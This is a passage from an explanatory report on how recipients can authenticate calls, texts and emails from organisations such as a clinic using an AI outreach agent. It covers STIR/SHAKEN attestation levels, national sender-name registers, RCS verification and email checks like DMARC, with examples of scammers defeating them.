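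The proofs establish different things, and some require more effort from the recipient than others. Later sections explain how each one works.

| Proof | What it can tell the recipient | What a forger must do | Who bears the cost | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a call by a phone company | Who: whether the caller may use the number | Lease a number, or find a careless phone company | Phone companies | Notice the mark, if her phone shows one |
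| Registered name on a text or call | Who: which organisation registered the name | Register a lookalike company or break into a sender's account | Sender | Read the name |
| Paid badge | Who, if the seller really checks | Pay, and pass whatever check there is | Sender | Know what the badge means |
| Code agreed in advance | Who: somebody who holds the code | Steal the code or trick someone into giving it away | Sender and recipient | Keep the code and compare it |
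| Independent check | Who, and whether the organisation really made the offer | Take over a number or account she already uses | Recipient, in time; sender, in staff | End the contact and get in touch herself |
| Disclosure | Whether it is a machine | Nothing: a scammer can lie or keep quiet | Sender, very little | Listen or read |
| Provenance mark | Whether AI made the content | Remove the mark or use a tool that adds none | Mostly AI developers | Usually, run a checking tool |
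| Agent credential | Who the AI acts for and what it may do | Steal a signing key or register a plausible company | Sender | Nothing, if her device checks it |

Proofs that need no effort from recipients suit people who are busy or tired of calls. But these proofs rely on the judgment of a phone company or badge seller, and if it makes a mistake, the recipient is misled. The independent check takes the most effort but requires the least trust in strangers.

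A clinic can tell a patient to hang up and ring the number on her letters, but a scammer can say the same and hope she won't bother, so she learns nothing from the advice unless she makes the call.

### When scammers buy the proof

Criminals can register companies and pay for badges too. Between 18 and 26 September 2025, police in Singapore arrested eight people suspected of helping syndicates get phone lines through shell companies. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Eight Persons Arrested For Suspected Involvement In Registering Shell Companies* (2025), the suspects were allegedly offered $500 to $1,700 to set up the companies, buy 90 to 480 corporate SIM cards and hand them over. If the largest reward went with the largest batch, each line in the name of a real registered company cost the syndicate about $3.50 in rewards.

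A verified name may also belong to a different organisation than the recipient has in mind. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll spent $100 to incorporate a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payments firm. He then paid $77 for the strictest kind of web certificate, and Apple's Safari browser showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of his site's address, as Willison (2017) recounts. Helme, another security researcher, points out that nobody had broken a rule, since company names don't have to be unique. The issuer still revoked the certificate in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate*.

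Some badges involve hardly any checking. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick deceives users and exposes them to impersonation scams (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

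A badge given out carelessly can be worse than none, because the people who gain most from it are those nobody would otherwise trust. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared websites that carried a TRUSTe privacy seal with sites that didn't. The security service SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sealed sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others, according to *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous and that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal. But if enough untrustworthy sites apply, most of the seals can still go to them despite a 12% refusal rate.

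The counterargument is that checks make fraud more expensive and leave a trail. The best evidence on cost comes from internal documents at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which Reuters obtained and Carrier Management (2025) republished. In Taiwan, advertisers who hadn't verified their identity produced twice as much problem advertising as those who had. Honest firms may have verified sooner, so this comparison proves little by itself. But Meta's tests also found that scam adverts fell by as much as 29% as soon as a country required verification. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that a Reuters reporter who tried to run test scam adverts on Meta could not select Taiwan or Singapore, the two places with strict rules.

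Much of the gain came from Meta's system showing the blocked adverts to users in other countries instead. Similarly, if clinics secure their texts but not their phone calls, scammers will probably phone instead.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters got calls in a cloned voice of President Biden. Lingo Telecom said it had carried 3,978 of them, and it had signed every one with the highest attestation, according to CyberScoop. With that attestation, a phone company vouches that it knows its customer and that the customer may use the number shown. Lingo had relied on the word of a marketing firm that had been its customer for 16 years, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

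So the calls carried false proof. Investigators still traced them from Lingo to the marketing firm and then to Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered them. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, values these signatures partly because they help to trace suspicious calls. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo. Telecompetitor reports that the company settled for $1 million and agreed to get independent records of each customer's identity and line of business.

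A trail helps only after the calls have gone out, and it may lead only to a minor participant. The eight people arrested in Singapore are suspected of supplying the phone lines, and the syndicates can recruit replacements. Nearly 15% of the subscribers in Singapore who let scammers use their lines in 2025 were repeat offenders, according to Caproasia, and some applied for new lines while police were still investigating them.

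### What stands in for proof of purpose

No proof in the table can show that a caller's purpose is honest, because that depends on what the caller later does with information such as a date of birth. Akerlof's remedies for the used-car problem include guarantees, brand names and licences, which give the seller something to lose but don't reveal what the seller intends.

A hospital that cheats patients has a lot to lose, because it calls the same families for decades and they can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Spence deliberately left out senders like this because he was writing about job seekers, who appear in the market too seldom to build a reputation. Authentication is useful here because a good reputation protects the recipient only if the call really comes from the organisation that earned it. A new charity offering help with benefits has no such record. Cui and colleagues raise the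 same concern about freelancers, because employers who rely on reputation may shut out newcomers. A long record can also lead people to skip the check, as Lingo found after 16 years.

Penalties work best against someone the authorities can reach, usually the company that does the checking. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam advert from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers.

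The sender can also limit what it asks for. The Singapore police tell the public that officials will never ask them to transfer money or reveal bank login details over the phone. A scammer who follows that rule gets neither. A clinic that has the woman on its list probably has her address too, so its AI agent could ask only whether she would like a kit sent to the address on file, without reading the address out. A scammer who copied that question would learn only whether she wants a kit. Limiting the request removes the profit from imitation, whereas the proofs in the table make imitation harder. It works even if she notices nothing and no other clinic does the same.

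This approach has limits. Clinics often ask for a date of birth so that they don't discuss someone's health with the wrong person, and an agent that doesn't ask has to say less about why it is calling. A scammer might also use a harmless first call to win trust for a second one. An agent that collects unpaid bills, like Assort Health's, has to mention money, but it could tell patients what they owe and let them pay through the account or phone number they already use.

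## Authenticating a phone call

The woman sees the clinic's number on her screen before its AI agent speaks. If she could rely on that number, she could base her decision on the hospital's record. Phone companies and regulators have tried several ways to make caller ID reliable.

### Why a phone can show a false number

Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) explains that a call carries two numbers. The Network Number identifies the call's origin to phone companies, and the Presentation Number is the one the recipient sees. The two usually match, but a caller can have good reasons to show a different number. A call centre that works for several hospitals needs to show the right hospital's number, and a clinic with dozens of lines may want every call to show its switchboard number.

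AI outreach often depends on the caller being able to choose which number is displayed. The company that runs a clinic's AI agent may place calls from its own data centre, through its own phone supplier, and display the clinic's number. A scammer can display the same number without the clinic's permission. Changing the displayed number on a traditional phone system takes special hardware or access to the phone network, according to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), but someone calling over the internet can often do it in software.

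A network that blocked every call with mismatched numbers would therefore block the clinic's calls as well as the scammer's. It needs a way to check whether a caller has the right to use the displayed number.

### One clinic call, step by step

In the United States, phone companies authenticate phone calls with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how it works.

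Suppose the clinic's agent rings the woman's mobile. The originating company, which puts the call onto the public network, creates a small block of data called a token. The token contains the calling number, the called number, the time and an attestation level of A, B or C, based on what the company knows about its customer. The company signs the token with a private cryptographic key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the matching public key. Any other companies that carry the call should pass the token on unchanged.

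The woman's phone company uses the public key to check the signature. If somebody has altered the token on the way, the check fails. A scammer can't reuse a genuine call's token on another call, because the called number and the time won't match. The woman's company also checks the certificate that links the key to the originating company. Eleven approved authorities can issue these certificates, and only to phone companies that the system's administrator has authorised.

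Her phone company then decides whether to show a tick, a warning such as "Scam Likely" or only the number, or to block the call. It can also use the attestation level as an input to the software that blocks or labels calls.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, knows its customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number | The clinic calls from a number that the signing company issued to it |
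| B | It put the call onto the network and knows its customer, but has not verified the right to the number | The clinic uses a second phone company for its AI calls and displays a number issued by the first |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A call centre abroad rings for the clinic, and the American company that brings the call into the country signs it |

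All three calls are genuine, but only the first gets an A. Bs are likely to be common in AI outreach, because a clinic that hires an AI supplier often keeps its old number but places its calls through a new originating company. That company can't see the records of the one that issued the number.

A delegate certificate can close this gap. The company that issued the number gives the clinic or its supplier a certificate showing the right to use that number, and the phone company originating the call checks the certificate. In 2024 the FCC declined to require companies to accept these certificates. In May 2026 it proposed recognising them as valid proof when one phone provider presents them to another, and asked whether ordinary businesses such as clinics should also be able to use them.

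The gap is wider when the AI supplier buys its phone service from a reseller, because the originating company then knows only the reseller. The FCC has proposed that the phone provider that deals directly with the caller should choose the level. It acknowledges the risk that the originating company might have to sign an A for a caller it knows nothing about.

### Adding a name, a logo and a reason

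Even a call with an A may show the woman only a number, and she may not recognize it as the clinic's. Rich Call Data extends the token to include the caller's name, a logo and a short reason for the call, such as "Appointment reminder". The signature covers these additions, so a company further along the route can't change them unnoticed.

Phone companies and their suppliers sell such services as branded calling, though some send the name and logo by a separate route. To join the scheme run by CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade body, a business must list every number it wants checked against outside databases and give a legal assurance that it has the right to use those numbers.

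The signature shows who supplied the name, but whether the name is true depends on the checks made before signing. A careless company could sign "Riverside Clinic" for anyone who typed it in. Even careful checks would not rule out a case like "Stripe, Inc", a properly registered company that shared its name with a more famous one. The signature also doesn't prove the reason for the call, because the caller writes that line. A clinic should keep it vague anyway, because anyone near the phone could read "Bowel cancer screening" and learn about the patient's health.

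In October 2025 the FCC proposed that phone companies should not show customers a call's A-level attestation unless they also show a verified name, so that a tick would not appear beside a bare number. But Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for phone companies, told the FCC to fix A-level attestation first, because a name that relies on a false A would make a scam more convincing.

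### What an A is worth

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software. In August, 54.8% of these calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025.

Of all calls in August, 33.8% arrived with an A, 5.7% with a B and 8.0% with a C. These add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the missing 7.3 points. It classed 3.2% of all calls as robocalls (automated calls). The share was 1.6% for calls with an A, 3.8% for a B and 7.8% for a C.

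So a call with an A is half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. To see how much the woman learns from an A, take 10,000 calls with these proportions. An A appears on 54 of the 320 robocalls (17%) and 3,326 of the 9,680 other calls (34%).

34% ÷ 17% ≈ 2

An A therefore doubles the odds that a call is not a robocall. The same calculation gave a factor of 90 for the clinic's proof in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because some scammers dial by hand and some robocalls are honest. Calls from the clinic's own AI agent might count as robocalls.

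Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, gave the FCC a worse figure in October 2025, saying that 48% of illegal calls had an A. A month earlier, TransNexus found that only 38% of all calls arrived with any signature. If both figures were right for the same calls, an A would be more common among illegal calls than among calls in general, which would make it a faint warning sign. But the samples differ, so the safer conclusion is that an A alone is weak evidence of an honest call.

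The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. An A means that the caller has the right to use the number, so any A on these calls was false. A B can be accurate, because it means that the phone company hasn't verified that right. The combined figure therefore doesn't show how often phone companies vouched for a forged number.

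Calls from invalid numbers are a cleaner test of carriers' attestations, because no caller could have a right to use those numbers. According to the FCC, TNS found that in the first half of 2025 certain top carriers gave an A attestation to about 8% of the calls they signed from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57%.

There are signs of improvement. In an earlier analysis of the ten phone companies that produced the most robocalls, 89.4% of their calls had an A attestation. TransNexus puts the figure at 71% for the ten worst signers in August 2026, though the companies on the list and the ranking method may have changed.

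### Missing and misleading signatures

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls with internet technology. If a company on the route hands the call over through older equipment, the signed token is lost. The biggest American carriers mostly avoid this among themselves, and TNS (2025) reports that 84% of the traffic between them was signed in the first half of that year. Losses are more common elsewhere, and 45% of all calls in August 2026 had no signature, so the woman should not conclude anything from a missing one.

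Some signatures may be removed deliberately. ACA International, a trade body for debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers route calls through old equipment to get rid of the signature. Its members have an interest in the matter because networks sometimes block their calls. In May 2026, the FCC proposed banning such routing when a modern route is available and requiring phone companies to block most unsigned calls that reach them over the internet. It also asked whether this would push dishonest phone companies onto the old equipment altogether.

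A false A rating is harder to prevent, because the company that vouches for a caller also earns money from the caller's traffic. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls an A because its customer had made a general promise to use only numbers it had a right to. The FCC now proposes that such a promise should not be enough, and wants companies to check the ownership, finances and record of any phone company that sends them calls. If adopted, these checks will start at least a year after the FCC publishes them.

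A small number of carriers may account for most illegal calls. ZipDX, a conference-call company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The FCC's robocall database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. The body that oversees call signing can expel phone companies and the authorities that issue certificates, but as far as the FCC knows, it has never suspended or removed one of those authorities.

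In September 2026 the FCC proposed a scorecard rating how well phone companies deal with robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

None of this stops a scammer who has a valid number. Criminals can put hundreds of SIM cards into a device called a SIM box, which turns internet calls into ordinary mobile calls. The mobile company issued those numbers, so it may legitimately give the calls an A. TNS cites SIM boxes as one reason for falling confidence in the A level. The phone lines that syndicates in Singapore allegedly got through shell companies would raise the same problem, because the lines do belong to those companies.

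### How Britain and India handle the number

British phone companies don't sign calls. Their main defence is to stop callers abroad from displaying British numbers. Since January 2025, Ofcom, the regulator, has expected them to block most calls from abroad that show a British landline number. Ofcom left out mobile numbers because travellers use them to ring home, and some providers then told it that scammers seemed to be switching to mobile numbers.

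In early 2026 Ofcom asked the mobile operators how many calls were arriving from abroad showing British mobile numbers. The total was about six times the number the operators knew to be genuine, and estimates for individual operators ranged from four to thirteen times. Some of the excess is legitimate, such as calls from self-employed people who rent a mobile number online, but nobody can yet separate those from calls with forged numbers.

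From 15 July 2027, British companies should therefore hide the number on any such call unless it arrives by a route that verifies it. Travellers' 4G and 5G calls pass through their home network, which checks the number. On an older 2G or 3G network, a traveller's number may show up as "withheld". Ofcom dropped a further plan to route all travellers' calls through their home networks where possible, because the cost would have outweighed the benefit. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia have chosen to ask the traveller's own operator, during the call, whether the customer is really abroad.

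These rules could hinder legitimate AI outreach. If a British clinic's supplier places calls from a data centre abroad, networks may block calls that show the clinic's landline number. If the clinic shows a mobile number instead, from next July patients could see only "withheld".

In India, when a call comes from a number that isn't in the recipient's contacts, the network supplies the name in the caller's subscriber record and the phone displays it. The caller can't simply type in a different name. The government told operators to start the service on 1 November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt mandates caller name display service for telecom users from Nov 1* (2026), and many had already done so by then, as Manorama News (2026) reports. The regulator had first suggested that customers should have to ask for the service, but agreed in 2025 to make it automatic with a right to opt out, according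 to Business Standard's *Trai aligns with DoT on CNAP* (2025).

A business can choose to display a different name if that name is a registered trademark or a trade name on the government's tax portal. If a clinic uses an outside supplier and doesn't do this, the woman might see the name of the supplier or of the employee who signed up for the line. A scammer who uses someone else's SIM card would appear under that person's name. The service so far covers only 4G and newer mobile networks, and it is too new for there to be good evidence of its effect on fraud.

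India labels calls from abroad "International Call", whereas the new British rule will produce a withheld number. An Ofcom survey from February 2026 suggests that the Indian label might deter more people from answering. 24% of British phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number, 17% a withheld number, and 8% an international number with a country code they didn't recognise. But the survey recorded what people said they would do, and a general label is not quite the same as an unfamiliar country code. Either approach would also make people less likely to answer a genuine call from abroad.

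### When networks label honest callers as spam

Call-labeling software uses calling patterns and spam reports as well as the signature, so it can flag an honest caller. A clinic that starts an AI campaign suddenly makes hundreds of short calls from one number, many of them unanswered, much as a scammer would. If some patients then report the number as spam, later patients may see a warning before they answer.

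Errors in the signing system add to the problem. T-Mobile told the FCC that some forwarded calls arrive without the right technical information, which leads to wrongful blocking and labelling. This could affect a clinic that forwards calls from its main line to an AI agent that then passes them on to a nurse's mobile. Convo, which relays calls for Deaf people through sign-language interpreters, fears that its users' calls will get a C and be blocked or marked as spam.

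The FCC has asked whether it should ban companies from blocking calls that have an A or labelling them as spam. A ban would help clinics, but it would also give scammers a guaranteed way past the filters as long as dishonest phone companies can still give their calls an A.

### What people make of "verified"

A correct label on an honest call may still mislead the recipient about other calls. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Edwards et al., 2024) tested a green circle containing a "V" above the words "Verified Number". The mark helped people decide to trust a call but not work out what the caller wanted, so it would have benefited a scammer with a valid number as much as a clinic.

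The label accurately showed that the phone company had verified the number, but a recipient can easily take it to mean that she can trust the caller. If the label makes her more willing to answer any call that carries it, honest or dishonest, it has made her less cautious without helping her tell the two apart.

A caller's name might work better than a tick, because the person answering can ask herself whether she has any connection with Riverside Clinic. In another evaluation described in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, people liked more context, such as how many other users had blocked a number. A block count would help against a number that a scammer has used for weeks, but not against one activated that morning. It could also count against the clinic if patients had blocked its number out of annoyance.

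People's preferences are a poor guide to what protects them. The trial with harmless imitations described earlier could test the mark if the imitations also carried it and came from validly held numbers.

### What a clinic should do first

Before paying for a logo, the clinic should ask its AI supplier which company signs the calls and which one issued the number. If one company does both, it can give the calls an A, the top attestation level, once it has checked that the clinic may use the number. If they are different companies, the clinic can move the number to the signing company or ask whether that company accepts a delegate certificate. The clinic should refuse any supplier that charges extra for a higher level. The FCC has proposed banning such charges because the level should depend only on what the signing company knows. A British clinic should also ask whether its calls enter the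 country from abroad.

The next decision is which number to show. Ofcom keeps a Do Not Originate list of numbers that trusted organisations, such as banks and public bodies, use only for receiving calls, and phone companies block calls that appear to come from those numbers. A hospital could put its switchboard number on such a list and use a separate, published number for outreach. Scammers could then no longer display the number patients know best. The hospital couldn't display it either, so patients would have to learn a new one.

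To find out whether networks are mislabelling its calls, the clinic can keep a test phone on each major mobile network, since one network may label a number that another does not. Staff can ring each phone every week from every outreach number, and should record exactly what appears on the screen. The clinic's own call records are less useful because, although a blocked call may produce an error code, a call labelled as spam looks like one that nobody answered.

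Answer rates can reveal problems that the test phones miss. Suppose 50% of patients normally answer, but only 35% do on one network. By the formula used earlier for the trial, detecting a gap that large takes about 170 calls on each network, so a clinic could check in a week or two. Patients on different networks may differ in age or income, so a sudden fall on one network is better evidence of a problem than a steady gap. Asking a few of the patients who didn't answer what their phones displayed would help confirm the cause.

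If the calls do carry a spam label, the clinic should take it up with its phone company and the firm whose software applied the label. It should avoid switching to a new number, because scammers do that too and patients who had saved the old one would no longer recognise the clinic. The clinic should also check whether it has been calling people too often, since patients may report a number that calls them five times about the same test, even if the calls are signed.

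## Authenticating a text message or an email

The clinic could text or email the woman instead of phoning her. Like a caller, the sender of a text can often choose what appears at the top of her screen. Email has stronger checks, but they confirm the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, and few people read that part.

### Why a fake text joins a real conversation

In many countries an organisation can show a name instead of a number on its texts. The clinic's messaging supplier types "Riverside" into a field, and phone companies deliver whatever the field contains unless a rule stops them. A scammer with an account at a careless supplier can type the same name.

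Phones group texts by sender name, so a scam text sent under a clinic's name appears in the same conversation as the clinic's real appointment reminders. *Text messages*, a help page from the Australian internet provider iiNet, warns customers about this. A patient who scrolls up to check finds real messages from her clinic, which make the scam more believable.

American networks don't accept sender names. They ask businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register themselves and the purpose of their messages, but the recipient still sees only a number.

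### How a name register works

Several countries now keep a register of sender names. In Australia, according to ACMA's *Australian telcos SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025), a clinic's name passes through these steps:

1. The clinic asks the phone company or messaging supplier that sends its texts to register "Riverside".
2. That company checks that the clinic has a legitimate reason to use the name.
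3. Whenever someone sends a text under a name, the phone companies that send and deliver it compare the name with the register.
4. If the name is on the register, the phone shows it. If not, the companies replace it with "Unverified", and the phone puts all such texts in a single thread.

According to ACMA's *Sending text messages with your business or organisation name*, the name must match the clinic's business name, company name, trademark or domain. Several organisations can register the same name if each has a valid claim to it. Two Riverside clinics could therefore appear under one name, just as "Stripe, Inc" was the true name of two companies.

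In Ireland the communications regulator, ComReg, approves each sender name itself. The applicant must also list the suppliers that will carry its texts, so a scammer with an account at any other supplier can't use the name.

### Singapore, Ireland and Australia

Singapore began with a voluntary register of sender names in March 2022. It blocked fakes of registered names, but scammers could still use any other name. *Full SMS Sender ID Registration is to be required by January 2023* (2022), from IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator, reports that scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. That drop overstates the register's effect, because late 2021 included a wave of fake texts in the name of OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. Texts accounted for about 10% of scam reports in 2021 as a whole, and still accounted for 8% in the second quarter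 of 2022.

Ireland started labelling unregistered sender names in July 2025 and planned to block them from October. ComReg postponed the blocking because genuine messages from too many companies were still being flagged, according to The Irish Times' *ComReg dropped plan to block scam mesages amid false positives* (2025). Staff could not say how many, according to an internal briefing.

ComReg's *Combatting Scam SMS* (2026) reports that the share of named texts that got the label had settled at 3–4% by August 2025, and *Nuisance Communications Interventions in Ireland* (McBride, 2026) puts it below 2.5% in May 2026. One large bank told ComReg that nobody had reported a fake under its name since the register began. That is good evidence that a register protects the names on it, though it comes from a single bank.

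| | Singapore | Ireland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration compulsory since | 31 January 2023 | 3 July 2025 | 1 July 2026 |
| What happens to an unregistered name | Networks block the text, after about six months of "Likely-SCAM" labels | Networks replace the name with "Likely Scam" | Networks replace the name with "Unverified" |
| Plans for blocking | In force | Postponed, with no new date | No date |
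| Evidence of effect | A 64% fall in text scams, from an unusually bad quarter | No reported fakes of one large bank's name | Too early to tell |

Australia's register had more than 17,000 names shortly before its launch, and Australians had lost nearly $18 million to text scams in the previous year (ACMA, *Some text messages to look different from 1 July*, 2026). If losses fall next year, it will be hard to tell how much the register contributed, because phone companies were already blocking scam texts, including more than 45 million in the first three months of 2026 (ACMA, 2026).

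### When the warning lands on an honest text

Marie Casey, a telecoms fraud specialist at a security vendor, belongs to a Dublin sailing club that texts members its bar's opening times. In Commsrisk's *How a Sailing Club Hacked Ireland's SMS Sender ID Registry*, she describes letting the registration deadline pass to see what would happen. Phones began to show the club's texts as "Likely Scam", and members told each other that someone had hacked the club or that it was sending viruses.

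When Casey tried to register the name, she had to pick the club's supplier from a list of 95. The software firm that handled the club's texts never told her which one to pick, so she picked all 95. That let anyone with an account at any of those suppliers use the club's name, which removed much of the protection. ComReg told the club to choose properly. By April 2026 its texts were being labelled "Likely Scam" again, and the club had moved to WhatsApp.

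Casey also asked people she met to show her their messages. Scams now came from ordinary Irish mobile numbers and short codes (the five-digit numbers businesses use for texts and payments), while many genuine businesses still hadn't registered their names. She concluded that a text marked "Likely Scam" is now almost certain to be genuine. Her sample is too informal to prove this, but it is plausible, because once scammers stop faking names, most of the remaining unregistered names will belong to honest organisations that missed the deadline or chose the wrong supplier.

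ComReg's *SMS Sender ID Registry* estimates that organisations sent 615 million automated texts in Ireland in 2024. If all of them carried sender names and 2.5% were labelled "Likely Scam", the label would appear on about 15 million texts a year. In August 2026 ComReg acknowledged that networks were still putting the label on some registered names too.

"Unverified" is the better wording because it is true of every text that carries it. But either label replaces the name of a clinic that registers late, and in Australia the clinic's message also appears in the same thread as the scams. Singapore's blocking avoids labelling honest senders as suspect, but their messages don't arrive.

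### Texts from ordinary numbers

A register of names doesn't stop scam texts sent from phone numbers. In March 2026 Ireland's health service warned of fake texts about medical cards, and the telecoms regulator, ComReg, lists several similar waves. ComReg has proposed capping how many texts a SIM card can send in a short time, blocking scammers' SIM cards automatically, and showing a warning page when someone taps a known scam link. Without a new law, it can't require phone companies to scan the content of texts, and the government has declined to make scanning the default.

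*Users really do respond to smishing* reports a field experiment in which every fake text came from a phone number, so a register of sender names would have stopped none of them. In November and December 2021 the researchers sent the texts to people who had agreed to a study of mobile messages without knowing that it involved scams. The texts included a Walmart gift card offer, a tax lawsuit threat and a Facebook login alert. Of the 260 people who received one in the first round, 44 (16.92%) tapped the link, replied or rang the number. In a second round with different messages, 25 of 195 (12.82%) responded, a difference that chance could explain.

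The paper reports that most people who explained their response thought the text was real because it seemed to come from a government agency or a local number. But only eight answers were usable, and five of those people knew the text was a scam when they responded. The three who believed it mentioned a local area code, important government information and a threat about their taxes. The researchers found no reliable difference in response between texts from local and toll-free numbers, although the groups were small.

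The 16.92% figure also counts every response as a success for the scammer. Half of the 22 people who texted back wrote only "STOP", which showed that their number was in use but not necessarily that they believed the message. Belief matters more for the clinic, so the true risk to patients is probably lower than 16.92%.

Later research has added more about how people judge messages than about how they respond to them. For example, a 2023 survey by Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum showed how often people mistake genuine texts for fakes. Pritom and colleagues found that studies since then have concentrated on who is susceptible, and that researchers have barely examined scams written by language models. They also cite American figures showing that reported losses to scam texts rose from $86 million in 2020 to $470 million in 2024. This rise doesn't show that people now respond more often, because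 scammers may have sent more texts or stolen more from each victim.

### Verified senders in RCS

Rich Communication Services, or RCS, is the successor to SMS. Google's messaging app uses it, and iPhones have supported it since 2024. A business's supplier creates a sender profile with the business's name, logo and contact details. Google or a phone company then confirms with someone at the business that the supplier may act on its behalf. Google has a large role because its servers run RCS for many phone companies. Each phone company can also decide whether to carry the sender. The recipient then sees the name and logo with a mark showing that the sender is verified.

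For AI outreach, RCS has a practical advantage over a registered SMS name because patients can reply. An AI agent that texts under a registered name can only make announcements. With RCS, the woman can ask the agent whether the test hurts and get an answer from the same verified sender.

The protection covers only business profiles, and people choose their own profile names in personal RCS chats. *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that the country's register doesn't apply to these chats or to Apple's iMessage, although phones show them alongside ordinary texts. Police had recorded more than 120 cases of scammers using such messages to pose as the postal service, SingPost. In November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts from posing as government agencies, and to hide unknown senders'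 profile names or show them less prominently than their phone numbers.

If the woman's phone can't receive RCS, the supplier will often send an SMS instead, without the verified mark. A clinic should find out which name or number that SMS will show.

### One email from the clinic

Suppose the clinic's AI agent emails the woman from an address at riverside.example, through a supplier called Outreach that runs its own mail servers. The email has two sender addresses. She sees the "From" address but not the return address for error reports, which is normally at Outreach's own domain.

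Her email provider can run three checks:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) uses a public list, which the owner of a domain publishes, of the servers that may send its mail. The provider looks up the domain in the hidden address and checks that the sending server is on its list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a digital signature. The sending server signs the email with a private key and names a domain, and the provider gets the matching public key from that domain's records. A valid signature shows that somebody with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
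- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the address the woman sees. The email passes if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the visible one. By default, a subdomain such as mail.riverside.example also counts as a match.

Without DMARC, a scammer could put his own domain in the hidden address and in the signature, pass SPF and DKIM, and still show the clinic's address as the sender. The table shows the results of the checks for four emails.

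| | Clinic, with the supplier's standard set-up | Clinic, after it lets the supplier sign for its domain | Scammer who fakes the clinic's address | Scammer who registers a similar domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain the woman sees | riverside.example | riverside.example | riverside.example | riverside-clinic.example |
| SPF succeeds for | outreach.example | outreach.example | scammer.example | riverside-clinic.example |
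| DKIM succeeds for | outreach.example | riverside.example | scammer.example | riverside-clinic.example |
| DMARC result | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

With the standard set-up, the genuine email fails for the same reason as the forged one. To fix this, the clinic publishes a public key for Outreach in its domain's records, and Outreach signs the emails on the clinic's behalf. The signature also usually remains valid if the woman has her email forwarded from an old account, even though the forwarding server won't be on the server list.

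The clinic also publishes a policy that asks email providers to take no action on emails that fail DMARC, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. Google and Yahoo have required large senders to have a DMARC policy since February 2024, but they accept "none" (no action), under which a forged email can still reach the inbox. Starting with "none" makes sense because providers send back reports that list the servers using the clinic's domain. Once emails from all its legitimate suppliers pass, the clinic can switch to "reject".

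A clinic that does this can also use BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification) to put its logo beside its emails in the inbox. A certificate company first checks that the clinic exists and has registered the logo as a trademark, and Gmail then adds a blue tick. Gmail shows no tick for the cheaper certificate, which doesn't require a trademark. The logo helps only if the woman knows where to look for it, since anyone can paste the same picture into the body of an email.

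Gmail's blue tick has failed at least once. In June 2023 the security engineer Chris Plummer received a fake UPS email with the tick beside it. The email had qualified through SPF alone, and Google responded by requiring DKIM as well.

### Fakes that pass every check

The scammer in the table's last column hasn't broken any rule, because he owns the similar domain. The text with the highest response rate in the smishing experiment used this trick. It was a fake Facebook alert with a link to "fecebook", and 9 of its 26 recipients responded, compared with 8 of 64 for the tax lawsuit text. The groups are too small for a precise estimate, but the misspelling didn't put everyone off.

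A scammer may not need a similar domain. Email apps on phones often show only the name in front of the address, and that name is free text, as in an SMS. DMARC doesn't check that name, so "Riverside Clinic" can appear in front of any address.

If a criminal steals the password to a clinic's account with its messaging supplier, the criminal's messages come from the right servers with the right signature, name and logo, so no check on the recipient's side will catch them. The clinic has to protect the account with a second login step and limit how many messages the AI agent can send before a person approves more.

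Honest senders also make fakes easier to believe when they use shortened links, which hide the domain that the checks are meant to confirm. A clinic that uses them gets its patients used to tapping links without seeing where they lead. Using several domains for bookings, results and surveys has a similar effect, because one more unfamiliar domain doesn't look odd to patients.

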